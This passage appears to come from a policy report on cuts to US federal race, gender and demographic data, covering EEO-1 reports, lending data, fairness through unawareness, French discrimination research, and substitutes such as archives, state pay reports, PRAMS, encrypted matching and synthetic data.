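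On the first mistake, some of the best evidence against Lucas comes from employers. At the public hearing recorded in the EEOC's *Meeting of August 11, 2026* (2026), David Fortney spoke for the Institute for Workplace Equality, whose members include some of the country's largest employers. He said the Labor Department audited employers more than 4,000 times during the first Trump administration, looked at EEO-1 data each time and never found a quota. He added that if the EEOC had found specific cases in sixty years of reports, it would presumably have cited them.

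Employers have a reason to say they obey the law, and a manager who quietly favours one group is unlikely to write down a quota that auditors could find. The audits are therefore better evidence against formal quotas than against informal pressure.

Conrad Miller (2017) studied a stronger form of pressure, the affirmative-action duties of federal contractors, which President Trump abolished in January 2025. Five years after an employer took on these duties, the Black share of its workforce had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept rising after an employer was no longer subject to the duties, which Miller attributes partly to better methods of screening applicants. Large employers without these duties also file EEO-1 reports, so the study does not measure the effect of the report itself. But the report alone is unlikely to push employers harder than the report and the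 duties together.

Lucas also thinks the reports are unnecessary because investigators learn much more from requests tailored to a particular complaint. According to DLN News (2026), Rachel Morrison, a former EEOC lawyer, said at the hearing that the agency enforces the bans on religious and pregnancy discrimination without any such reports.

Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against the proposal, replied that staff use the reports to check whether one worker's complaint fits a wider pattern. The EEOC recently used a report similarly in its investigation of Vallarta Food, which it suspects of discriminating against non-Hispanic workers. It defended its demand for records by citing an EEO-1 report showing that nearly all the company's employees were Hispanic. So the reports can be useful even when they aren't strictly necessary. The former commissioner Chai Feldblum warned in Fortune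 (2026) that investigators could have trouble if employers stopped collecting the data for a time, since even a tailored request cannot produce records that employers didn't keep.

The administration does want some racial data. Fortney noted that it is asking universities for more detailed figures on their staff than the EEO-1 requires, because it says it needs them to detect unlawful discrimination.

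### Does a disparity prove discrimination?

A gap between groups doesn't prove discrimination, and bias auditors agree with the critics about this. Gonzalez thinks family background, education, values and personal choices explain much more of the gap than discrimination does. He also quotes an email from Early, who says that if you divide a population into categories, some categories will always be above average and some below.

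Early's point is true but explains very little. Suppose a lender approves 70% of its 100,000 applicants. If someone splits all 100,000 at random into two equal groups, the chance that the groups' approval rates differ by more than 0.6 percentage points is below 5%. A lasting gap of 10 points between large racial groups must therefore have a cause other than chance, though that cause may not be discrimination.

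Finding the cause of a disparity takes more data. When economists added credit scores to mortgage records, most of the racial gap in denials disappeared, which helped the lenders' case. Critics measuring the gap and lenders explaining it both needed records that included race.

The other half of the argument is that liability for disparities makes companies decide by race. In his 2025 order against disparate-impact enforcement, President Trump said the doctrine was "mandating, rather than proscribing, discrimination" (quoted in *Race-Conscious Data*, Lin 2026). An employer does decide by race if it discards a test because of the race of the people who did well on it. But a company can often reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by race. For example, the manufacturer of the health-cost algorithm and the researchers who audited it reduced a disparity by changing which outcome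 the software predicted, and the change applied to every patient.

However, they chose the new target partly because of its effect on Black patients, and some people also object to choosing a race-neutral rule for its racial effects. Whether that is wrong is a question of values. Researchers would need data on race to find out how often companies go further and secretly adjust individual decisions by race.

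In any case, this is an argument about liability. Congress could abolish disparate-impact claims and still publish the statistics.

### What does the collection cost?

Lucas put the cost of the workforce reports to employers at about $275 million a year, compared with her agency's budget of $435 million. Her claim that more than two million employers have to file can't be right for the EEO-1, which only larger employers file. Kotagal cited agency data on about 73,000 employers with 56 million workers. Even if the EEO-1 accounted for the entire $275 million, the average cost would be about $3,800 per employer, or $5 per worker.

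In small-business lending, the main fear is that reporting costs will reduce credit. The Texas Bankers Association and other lenders challenged the 2023 rule in court, partly because they thought the CFPB had underestimated the costs. A federal judge rejected their arguments in August 2024, and they appealed. The agency later moved towards their position. Its *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2025), the proposal behind the 2026 rule, said that a broad rule could disrupt lending and that smaller lenders might struggle with it and produce poor data. The agency preferred to start with the largest lenders and the most basic facts, and perhaps add more later, as the government had done with mortgage data.

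The CFPB's own estimates, which Silver compares, suggest that the cost of reporting is small. Ongoing costs under the 2023 rule would have been $8 to $34 per application, and the 2026 cuts save $1 to $8. If a lender approves half its applicants, then at the top of each range, reporting under the 2023 rule would cost $68 per loan made, and the cuts would save $16. On a $50,000 loan, $68 is 0.14% of the amount borrowed, which seems unlikely to deter many lenders. On a $2,000 loan it is 3.4%, so the cost objection is stronger for very small loans.

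These figures understate the benefit to some lenders. A lender that no longer has to report saves the full cost, and figures for ongoing costs exclude the initial expense of software and training. But Silver notes that the 2023 rule would have excused banks from separate reports under the Community Reinvestment Act. The CFPB has brought those reports back for banks that remain covered, which could cancel their savings.

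Collecting less data also has drawbacks for other people. The Insights Association's *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) predicts "significant costs and huge risk" for businesses that rely on market research, but the association lobbies for that industry and gives no figure. In a filing quoted in a letter from 26 senators, the Census Bureau concedes that its proposal "deteriorates the accuracy" of other statistics, including poverty and unemployment rates. The Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Defend “Clear Meaning of the Constitution” From Proposed Census Change* (2026) reproduces the letter.

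How much to spend on detecting discrimination is partly a matter of values. But the claim that reporting would noticeably reduce lending is factual, and the CFPB's estimates are evidence against it for all but the smallest loans.

### Could the records be used against people?

Schneider (2026) reports in *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered* that the administration also says demographic questions endanger people's privacy and discourage them from answering the census. He points out that the administration had banned the 2020 census's privacy protections only that summer. It also plans to link records from other federal agencies to decide whom the census should count. The government could therefore end up with more information about each person even if the form asks fewer questions.

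The worry that governments will misuse demographic data has a strong historical basis. In 1942 the Census Bureau gave the Army counts of Japanese Americans by neighbourhood, which helped the Army round them up for internment. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer later found that in 1943 the Bureau also gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry around Washington. A wartime law had suspended the usual confidentiality. The 1942 data contained only totals, so removing names doesn't make racial data harmless.

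Some supporters of bias research share this fear. Lin defends collecting racial data but also discusses the risks of surveillance and commercial use. She is especially concerned that the government has paid Palantir, a data-analysis company, to combine agencies' records on Americans.

The risk varies with the kind of record. An EEO-1 report contains headcounts, and EEOC staff who disclose one can face a fine or prison. Requests made for a particular investigation can be more intrusive. The EEO-1 does not ask about religion, so when the agency investigated antisemitism at the University of Pennsylvania, it had to request information about Jewish employees. In November 2025 it went to court to obtain names and contact details, over the objections of the university and of Jewish groups there. Replacing routine headcounts with requests like this could expose individuals more.

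Not collecting data on race gives limited protection, because an official who wanted to target a group could estimate race from surnames and addresses. The privacy argument is strong against detailed, named records that agencies can share freely, but much weaker against published totals for large areas or workforces. People will weigh the danger differently depending on how much they trust future governments, and the groups that could benefit most from bias research may also be the most at risk if the data is misused.

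### Fairness through unawareness

If racial records are risky, a company might prefer to keep race out of its model and its files. Researchers use the term "fairness through unawareness" for the idea that a model cannot discriminate by race if it is never given data on race. The model's prediction is Ŷ = *f*(X), where the inputs X exclude the protected attribute A. Two people with identical inputs then get the same prediction whatever their race, which rules out the most direct kind of unequal treatment.

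When a model's inputs exclude race, other inputs can still carry information about it. Suppose 500 white and 500 Black people apply to a lender, and both groups are equally likely to repay. In the past, the lender's staff approved 80% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The lender trains a model to imitate those decisions, using applicants' neighbourhoods but not their race.

| | North side | South side |
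|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 400 | 100 |
| Black applicants | 100 | 400 |
| Share the staff approved | 72% | 48% |
| Model's decision, with a cut-off of 50% | Approve everyone | Reject everyone |

The model approves 400 of the 500 white applicants and 100 of the 500 Black applicants. The impact ratio was 0.5 for the staff's decisions and is 0.25 for the model's, even though the model was not given anyone's race. The model learned the staff's bias through applicants' neighbourhoods, and the cut-off made that bias worse.

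If the lender instead approved a random 72% of northern applicants and 48% of southern ones, it would approve 67% of white and 53% of Black applicants, a smaller gap than before. Removing race can therefore help or harm, and a lender without data on race cannot tell which has happened.

Some developers go further and try to remove every trace of group membership from a model's internal representation, the numbers it converts each person's data into before making a prediction. Parikh and colleagues tested this in 1,860 training runs, using five tabular datasets and two tasks that involved detecting disease in chest X-rays. In some runs they removed half or three-quarters of one group's positive cases to make the groups' underlying rates differ more.

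None of the models received the protected attribute as an input, but the researchers could often recover it from the ordinary models' representations. Their classifiers scored from 0.63 for the Taiwanese credit data to 0.98 for the X-rays, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

They then compared the ordinary models with models that used full or partial removal. Full removal makes the groups' representations look alike overall, while partial removal makes them look alike only among people with the same outcome, such as those who have the disease. The table shows the gap in error rates between groups, in percentage points, when half of one group's positive cases were missing.

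| Task | Ordinary model | Full removal | Partial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 28 | 40 | 8 |
| Dutch census | 5 | 31 | 3 |
| Communities and crime | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Taiwanese credit | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| COMPAS | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Full removal made selection rates almost equal, but it widened the gap in error rates in four of the seven tasks. It also made the models less accurate, especially on the tabular data.

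The problem arises when the groups really do differ in how common the outcome is. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another have a disease, and a model flags 45% of each. It must miss at least 15% of the first group and wrongly flag at least 15% of the second. In general, if *e* is a group's error rate and π the share of the group with the outcome, a model with equal selection rates must satisfy:

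*e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ |π₁ − π₂|

Partial removal narrowed the gap in six of the seven tasks and reduced accuracy only slightly. But both kinds of removal require the developer to know each person's group during training, so a company without demographic data could not use them.

Parikh and colleagues show that hiding group membership more thoroughly can make a model less fair by one common measure. However, they created some of the differences between groups artificially, and even full removal of group information left traces of it. They also did not test the simpler step of deleting a race column.

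### Discrimination research in France

An experiment in France tested unawareness on human decision-makers. The public employment service sent some employers ordinary résumés and others anonymous ones, and Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon published the results in 2015. Employers who could not see names were less likely to interview minority applicants. The employers had volunteered, so they may already have been unusually open to these applicants, and anonymity stopped them from making allowances for a weaker résumé. The researchers could detect the effect on minority applicants only because they knew which applicants came from immigrant families or poor neighbourhoods.

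Data on race and ethnicity is harder to get in France than in the United States. A 1978 law generally forbids organisations to process data on racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as consent and approved research. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity may use facts such as birthplace but may not classify people by race. Supporters of these limits appeal to the republican principle that the state should treat citizens without distinction of origin. Many also remember that the wartime Vichy government kept registers of Jews.

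French researchers have still found a lot of discrimination. In a 2021 study for the labour ministry, testers sent 9,600 fictitious applications for 2,400 jobs, and applicants with North African names were 31.5% less likely to get a reply. Fabien Jobard and René Lévy (2009) had observers record the apparent ethnicity of people whom police stopped in Paris, and found that police stopped people who looked Black about six times as often as those who looked white. The national statistics office and a demographic institute also run a large survey, *Trajectories and Origins*, which asks where people's parents were born. In 2019–20, 18% of adults under 50 reported unfair treatment or discrimination in the previous five years, up from 14% a decade earlier.

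France has no routine records of race like the HMDA data or the EEO-1, and no official table of surnames by race with which to estimate the missing information. Parents' birthplace also stops being a useful proxy for race after two generations. A Black woman whose grandparents came from Mali may look the same in the data as anyone else with French-born parents.

These gaps also limit audits of algorithms. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of a model that the family benefits agency used to choose households for investigation. In 2023, the group showed that low income, unemployment and single parenthood raised a household's risk score. Without ethnic data on the households, the group could not measure how often the model selected families of African origin compared with others.

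France is also a rough test of whether avoiding counting by race reduces discrimination. Lincoln Quillian and colleagues (2019) combined 97 hiring experiments from nine countries and found the highest rate of discrimination in France. Germany does not record race either, and its rate was much lower. These countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that France's restrictions cause discrimination, but it does not support the hope that they reduce it. This evidence matters more to people who oppose racial statistics because they expect discrimination to fall than to people who oppose them on principle.

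## Can archives, states and private data replace federal collection?

French researchers have partly made up for missing racial statistics with experiments and special surveys, and American researchers are now looking for substitutes too. A full substitute would have to meet four conditions. It should cover the same people, employers or lenders as the federal data. Answers should be compulsory, because employers with bad records will rarely volunteer them. The questions and methods should stay the same from year to year, so that changes in the data reflect real changes. Independent researchers should be able to use the data.

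Federal data do not always pass all four tests either. EEO-1 reports, for example, are compulsory and cover most large private employers, but outsiders can usually study individual employers' reports only under confidentiality agreements.

### Archives

Harvard's Library Innovation Lab made one of the largest copies of federal data by downloading the files listed on data.gov, the government's catalogue. In October 2025 it opened a search page for the collection, which then held more than 311,000 datasets (Library Innovation Lab, 2025). The lab digitally signs each package of data so users can check that nobody has changed it since.

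The collection has gaps because the Library Innovation Lab uses a "shallow crawl", which saves only the files that a catalogue entry links to directly. If the entry leads to a web page with further links, someone has to collect the data separately, which can be slow. One archivist told Inside Higher Ed that she had to download 400 files by hand for a single dataset.

Volunteers with the Data Rescue Project, more than 900 in all, saved over 2,500 datasets in its first year, according to the project's *A Year in Data Rescue*. Its portal now lists 3,458 datasets, including other groups' rescues. Most of the copies are in DataLumos, an open archive run by the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR) at the University of Michigan. People had downloaded the project's files there almost 3,000 times by July 2025, according to Ithaka S+R's *Preserving At-Risk Public Data*.

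Archived copies also let researchers see what an agency has changed. In *Data that taxpayers have paid for and rely on is disappearing* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2025), two ICPSR researchers describe a preliminary review of 232 federal datasets. Agencies had substantially altered 49% of them, for instance by replacing "gender" with "sex", and had documented only 13% of the changes. A researcher unaware of such a change could mistake answers about gender identity for answers about sex. The Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Federal Data* (2026) notes that the law on data.gov does not specify whether agencies may remove data and does not explicitly require them to keep old versions. An outside archive may therefore have the only earlier copy.

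Volunteers can copy only public data, and some of the most useful records for discrimination research are confidential, including tax returns and most individual EEO-1 reports. The ICPSR researchers counted 354 restricted datasets that had become unavailable by August 2025 because of layoffs and funding cuts.

An archived dataset keeps the original's coverage and is often easier to use, but archiving cannot produce data for future years.

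### Continuing a dataset outside government

Outside groups can sometimes continue a federal data series after the government stops updating it. In May 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) stopped updating its database of weather disasters that cost at least $1 billion. Climate Central (2025), a non-profit research group, relaunched it that October with 417 disasters. By September 2026 it listed 453, according to Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters*.

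Climate Central could do this because the method was already in peer-reviewed papers, it had hired Adam Smith, who had led the project at NOAA for 15 years, and it had the money to maintain the database. Most importantly, it could get the inputs, which come from more than a dozen public and private sources. Some had not been available outside government, but Smith said that Climate Central had replicated all the sources and partnerships, according to *Billion-dollar disaster data returns* (Glasser, 2025).

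The revived database still depends on the government because its sources include federal records of disaster aid, crop losses and flood insurance claims. The Federation of American Scientists warns that it may also carry less weight with policymakers than an official database. A court could likewise give less weight to an audit that relied on an advocacy group's benchmark.

The CDC's Social Vulnerability Index would be a good candidate for a similar revival. The CDC calculates it from American Community Survey figures using a published method, so a university could produce new editions for as long as the survey continues. Chris Marcum, a former senior statistician at the White House budget office, told the Library Innovation Lab (2026) that outside groups could restore many deleted data tools because the underlying data had stayed public. He contrasted these tools with official reports that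 summarise confidential records. The EEOC's yearly tables of workers by race and sex are such reports, so nobody outside the agency could produce the next edition.

Private groups also cannot replace the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database, because they cannot make federal agencies hand over misconduct records. A 2022 executive order told the agencies to supply those records, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The nearest substitute is the National Police Index, in which the Invisible Institute, a non-profit newsroom in Chicago, publishes police officers' employment histories from state records. Reporters can use it to trace officers who move between departments, but it does not cover federal officers, and the histories often omit why an officer left.

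### State pay reports

Unlike a non-profit, a state can require employers to report data. Since 2021, California has required yearly reports from private employers with at least 100 workers, including at least one in the state. Employers count their California workers by race, sex and job category, as in the EEO-1, and also report pay and hours, which the EEO-1 leaves out. An employer that fails to file can face a penalty of $100 per worker for the first failure and $200 per worker for later ones.

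California's reports are compulsory and in some ways better than the federal ones, but they cover only part of a national employer's workforce. If a retailer has 2,000 of its 20,000 workers in California, the reports cover only a tenth of its workforce. The reports have used the EEO-1's ten job categories, but a 2025 law replaces these with 23 from 2027. The new categories are more detailed but do not fit neatly inside the old ones, so long-term trends will be harder to follow. California publishes only totals and keeps each employer's report confidential, so independent researchers cannot use the reports to study segregation between workplaces.

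Illinois is more open. Employers with at least 100 workers in the state must apply every two years for an equal pay certificate and submit a list of workers with their pay, race and sex. The state keeps those lists confidential. But corporations must also give the Illinois secretary of state workforce figures similar to those in the EEO-1, and the law requires the secretary to publish each corporation's figures. The federal government does not routinely publish such figures for individual companies, although in 2023 the Labor Department released many federal contractors' EEO-1 reports in response to a records request.

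Both Illinois requirements apply only to employers that must file the EEO-1, so they could lapse if the EEOC ends that report, unless the legislature rewrites them. Massachusetts has the same problem because it has collected copies of large employers' federal reports since 2025. California removed a similar federal filing condition from its law in 2022, so its reports should continue.

California and Illinois together have only about 15% of US jobs. Like the EEO-1, their reports also lack data on rejected applicants, which is the main limitation for audits of hiring tools.

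### The pregnancy survey

States were already collecting the data for the Pregnancy Risk Assessment Monitoring System (PRAMS) when the federal government cut its part of the work. Health departments in 46 states and four other jurisdictions run voluntary surveys of new mothers, and their data represent 81% of US births (Institute for Women's Policy Research, 2026). The CDC kept the data consistent by providing standard procedures, shared core questions, a common data system, and uniform cleaning and weighting (Washington State Department of Health, 2026).

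Weighting matters because states often survey a larger share of mothers from small groups than from large ones. Suppose a state has 90,000 births to white mothers and 10,000 to Black mothers, and surveys 1,000 of each. If 10% of the white mothers and 20% of the Black mothers had a complication, the raw average is 15%. Weighting each answer by the number of mothers it represents gives the correct figure, 11%. Statisticians also adjust for mothers who do not reply. If two states made these adjustments differently, a gap between their rates could come from the method rather than the mothers' health.

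The CDC put its PRAMS team on leave in April 2025. *National PRAMS Convening Report* (Hamad, Handler and colleagues, 2026) found that the team was still on leave in October 2026 and that the public portal, with nearly 40 years of data from many states, was still offline.

The CDC Foundation, a non-profit that supports the agency, has hired the research firm Far Harbor to take over some of the central work. The firm was hired to clean and weight the 2024 and 2025 data and to prepare public research files for 2023 to 2025. If it completes this work, researchers will regain much of what they lost for those years. Hamad and colleagues still call the arrangement a stopgap, even though two of the four authors work on the contract and so have little reason to play down what it can achieve.

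Until those files appear, researchers have to ask each state separately and then make the data comparable. *Federal Disruptions to the Pregnancy Risk Assessment Monitoring System (PRAMS)* (Hodgman, 2026) cites an August 2025 survey of 37 sites, in which only 31% said they had full capacity to answer researchers' requests. If the other sites were similar, about 15 of the 50 would have that capacity.

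The data are also becoming less comparable over time. Mississippi stopped collecting data for most of 2025. Washington did not begin surveying mothers about 2025 births until that October, and it planned to survey six monthly groups instead of twelve, according to WA PRAMS (2026). It is also making fewer recruitment calls because it lacks staff. Mothers who take part only after a call may differ from those who answer a letter, so a change in the results could come from the change in recruitment.

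Most sites are collecting again, but on one-year funding. Hodgman writes that the standard federal grant of $175,000 a year has not risen in 15 years and covers less than half the costs at many sites. In March 2026 the CDC filed *Pregnancy Risk Assessment Monitoring System (PRAMS)* (2026), asking the White House to approve three more years of data collection, but approval would not bring back the staff.

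Some places are building their own replacements for federal data. The Louisiana Public Health Institute's *The Disappearance of Pregnancy Risk Assessment Monitoring System (PRAMS)* presents a state data collaborative as a partial solution. The collaborative could help a Louisiana hospital check whether its patients resemble other mothers in the state, but not whether they resemble mothers elsewhere.

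### Other surveys

Sometimes the best substitute is another survey, often a federal one. The National Health Interview Survey has asked about food security, so researchers could use it to compare food security by race. Its questions cover the past 30 days, while the main measure in the discontinued food security survey covered a year, so joining the two series would create a false rise or fall. The American Community Survey identifies federal employees, so it can replace FedScope's race data for the federal workforce as a whole, but not for individual agencies.

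The Federal Reserve Banks run a yearly survey that asks small-business owners about their race and whether lenders approved their credit applications. Firms choose whether to take part, and the published results do not name lenders. The results can suggest that Black owners have more trouble getting credit from online lenders, but they cannot show which lender to investigate.

The largest private source on transgender people is the 2022 U.S. Trans Survey, which had more than 92,000 respondents. That is far more than any federal survey could reach, but they all volunteered, and the survey has no comparison group of other adults. The California Health Interview Survey draws a random sample and asks about gender identity, but it covers only one state.

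### Asking users, and trusting someone else with the answers

Companies can ask their own users for demographic information, as LinkedIn does. Users' own answers avoid the errors of estimating race from names and addresses, but many people leave the questions blank, partly because they fear the answer will count against them. A company can reduce that fear by asking after it has made its decision about the user. But the company still controls the data and decides whether outsiders see the results.

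Michael Veale and Reuben Binns (2017) proposed giving protected attributes to a trusted third party. A lender, for instance, would send its decisions to an organisation that knows applicants' race and get back only each group's approval rate, without learning any individual's race.

Airbnb uses a version of this for its US rentals. An outside contractor looks at users' photographs and first names, without their account details, and records the race that a stranger would probably perceive. Airbnb reported that in 2021, guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of their booking attempts and guests perceived as white in 94.1%. Perceived race is the right measure because hosts react to what they see. But the test is not an independent audit, because Airbnb chose what to measure and published the results itself.

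### Encrypted matching

Encryption can reduce the need to trust anyone with the full data. Suppose one employer pays women $50 million a year, another pays women $70 million, and they want to publish only the total. The first splits its 50 into two numbers, 812 and −762, and sends each to a computer run by a different organisation. The second does the same with its 70, splitting it into −305 and 375. The first computer adds the numbers it receives and gets 507, and the second gets −387. These add up to 120, the correct total, and neither computer has seen either employer's figure.

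Boston has used this method since 2015 to measure pay gaps. In 2017, 114 employers with about 167,000 workers took part, and women earned 76 cents for every dollar men earned. Those employers employed about 16% of the area's workforce and had all volunteered, so the real gap may have been wider. They reported pay by EEO-1 job category, a format they already used for the federal government.

More complex versions can match two files about the same people. In 2022 Instagram began inviting some US users to report their race to the polling firm YouGov, which split the encrypted answers among several outside institutions. Instagram could then compare how its systems treated different groups without seeing individual answers.

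These systems still have to limit what users can ask. Anyone who could get the number of Black applicants among 100 people, and then among 99 of them, could work out whether the person left out is Black. Operators therefore have to block questions about small groups or add noise to the answers, so the groups with the fewest records get the least precise results. Encryption also only protects data that somebody has already collected, so these systems cannot match applicants to their race if no one has recorded it.

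### Commercial data

Data brokers sell estimates of Americans' race, and companies such as Revelio Labs estimate the make-up of employers' workforces from online profiles. The coverage is broad but uneven, since office workers are more likely than warehouse workers to have a professional profile. Many of these estimates rely on names, so they share the weaknesses of BISG. Outsiders usually cannot check the method, and a vendor can change it without notice, which would make one year's figures impossible to compare with the next year's.

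Nico Neumann, Catherine Tucker and Timothy Whitfield (2019) tested data brokers' profiles of web users in Australia and found that the profiles identified sex correctly only 42% of the time on average, worse than guessing. One likely reason is that household members share computers. Profiles tied to a name and address should be more accurate, but a buyer would have to compare them with people's own answers to know by how much.

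Payroll companies have more reliable data because employers give them workers' recorded race and actual pay. But these companies do not have to share the data with researchers, and their clients may stop recording race if the EEO-1 ends.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are records that a computer generates to resemble real ones. They protect privacy because no record describes a real person, and developers can make as many as they like. But they can contain only the disparities in the original data or the developers' assumptions.

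Take again the lender that approves 80% of applicants from group A and 60% from group B in both a richer and a poorer neighbourhood. A developer knows each neighbourhood's approval rate and racial make-up, but not who was approved. To generate applicants with both a race and a decision, she has to assume how the two are connected. The simplest assumption is that race makes no difference among neighbours:

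Pr(approved | neighbourhood, race) = Pr(approved | neighbourhood)

Her artificial applicants will then show a gap of about 3 percentage points, when the real gap is 20. Weighting by probability gave the same wrong answer because it relies on the same assumption. Generating a million records would only make the wrong answer look more precise.

If the original records include race, synthetic versions can reproduce a disparity, but they may blur the patterns in small groups. The safest way to use synthetic records is to develop an analysis on them, which the agency can then run on the real ones. This widens access to confidential data, but the agency must still collect the data and employ people to run the analysis.

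Some researchers have tried using language models in place of survey respondents. James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to answer opinion questions as people with particular characteristics would. On average, its answers were close to those in a real survey, but individual answers varied too little, and the same prompt gave different results a few months later. Newer models may imitate people better, but they still could not reveal a new racial gap in lending that nobody had recorded.

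### The best available substitutes

For the datasets that matter most to bias audits, the position in December 2026 is as follows.

| Lost or threatened dataset | Best substitute | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gender identity in federal surveys | Archived answers, the U.S. Trans Survey and California's health survey | New national comparisons with other adults |
| Race in FedScope | American Community Survey | Figures for each agency |
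| National Law Enforcement Accountability Database | National Police Index | Federal officers, and most misconduct records |
| Social Vulnerability Index | New editions that outsiders could calculate from the American Community Survey | Someone to produce them, and official status |
| PRAMS | State files now, and the contractor's files for 2023 to 2025 when ready | The older multi-state files, CDC coordination and secure funding |
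| Household food security survey | National Health Interview Survey | A continuous series on the same measure |
| EEO-1 reports (proposed to end) | California's reports, and Illinois's if its law survives | Most other states, and a way to follow workplaces nationally |
| Fields and lenders cut from Section 1071 data | Federal Reserve Banks' small-business survey | Application records, with prices and reasons for denial, from named lenders |
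| Race in the 2030 census (proposed to end) | American Community Survey and the 2020 surname table | Exact counts for small areas, and up-to-date surnames |
| 2025 American Community Survey records (delayed) | The 2024 records | Anything that changed after 2024 |
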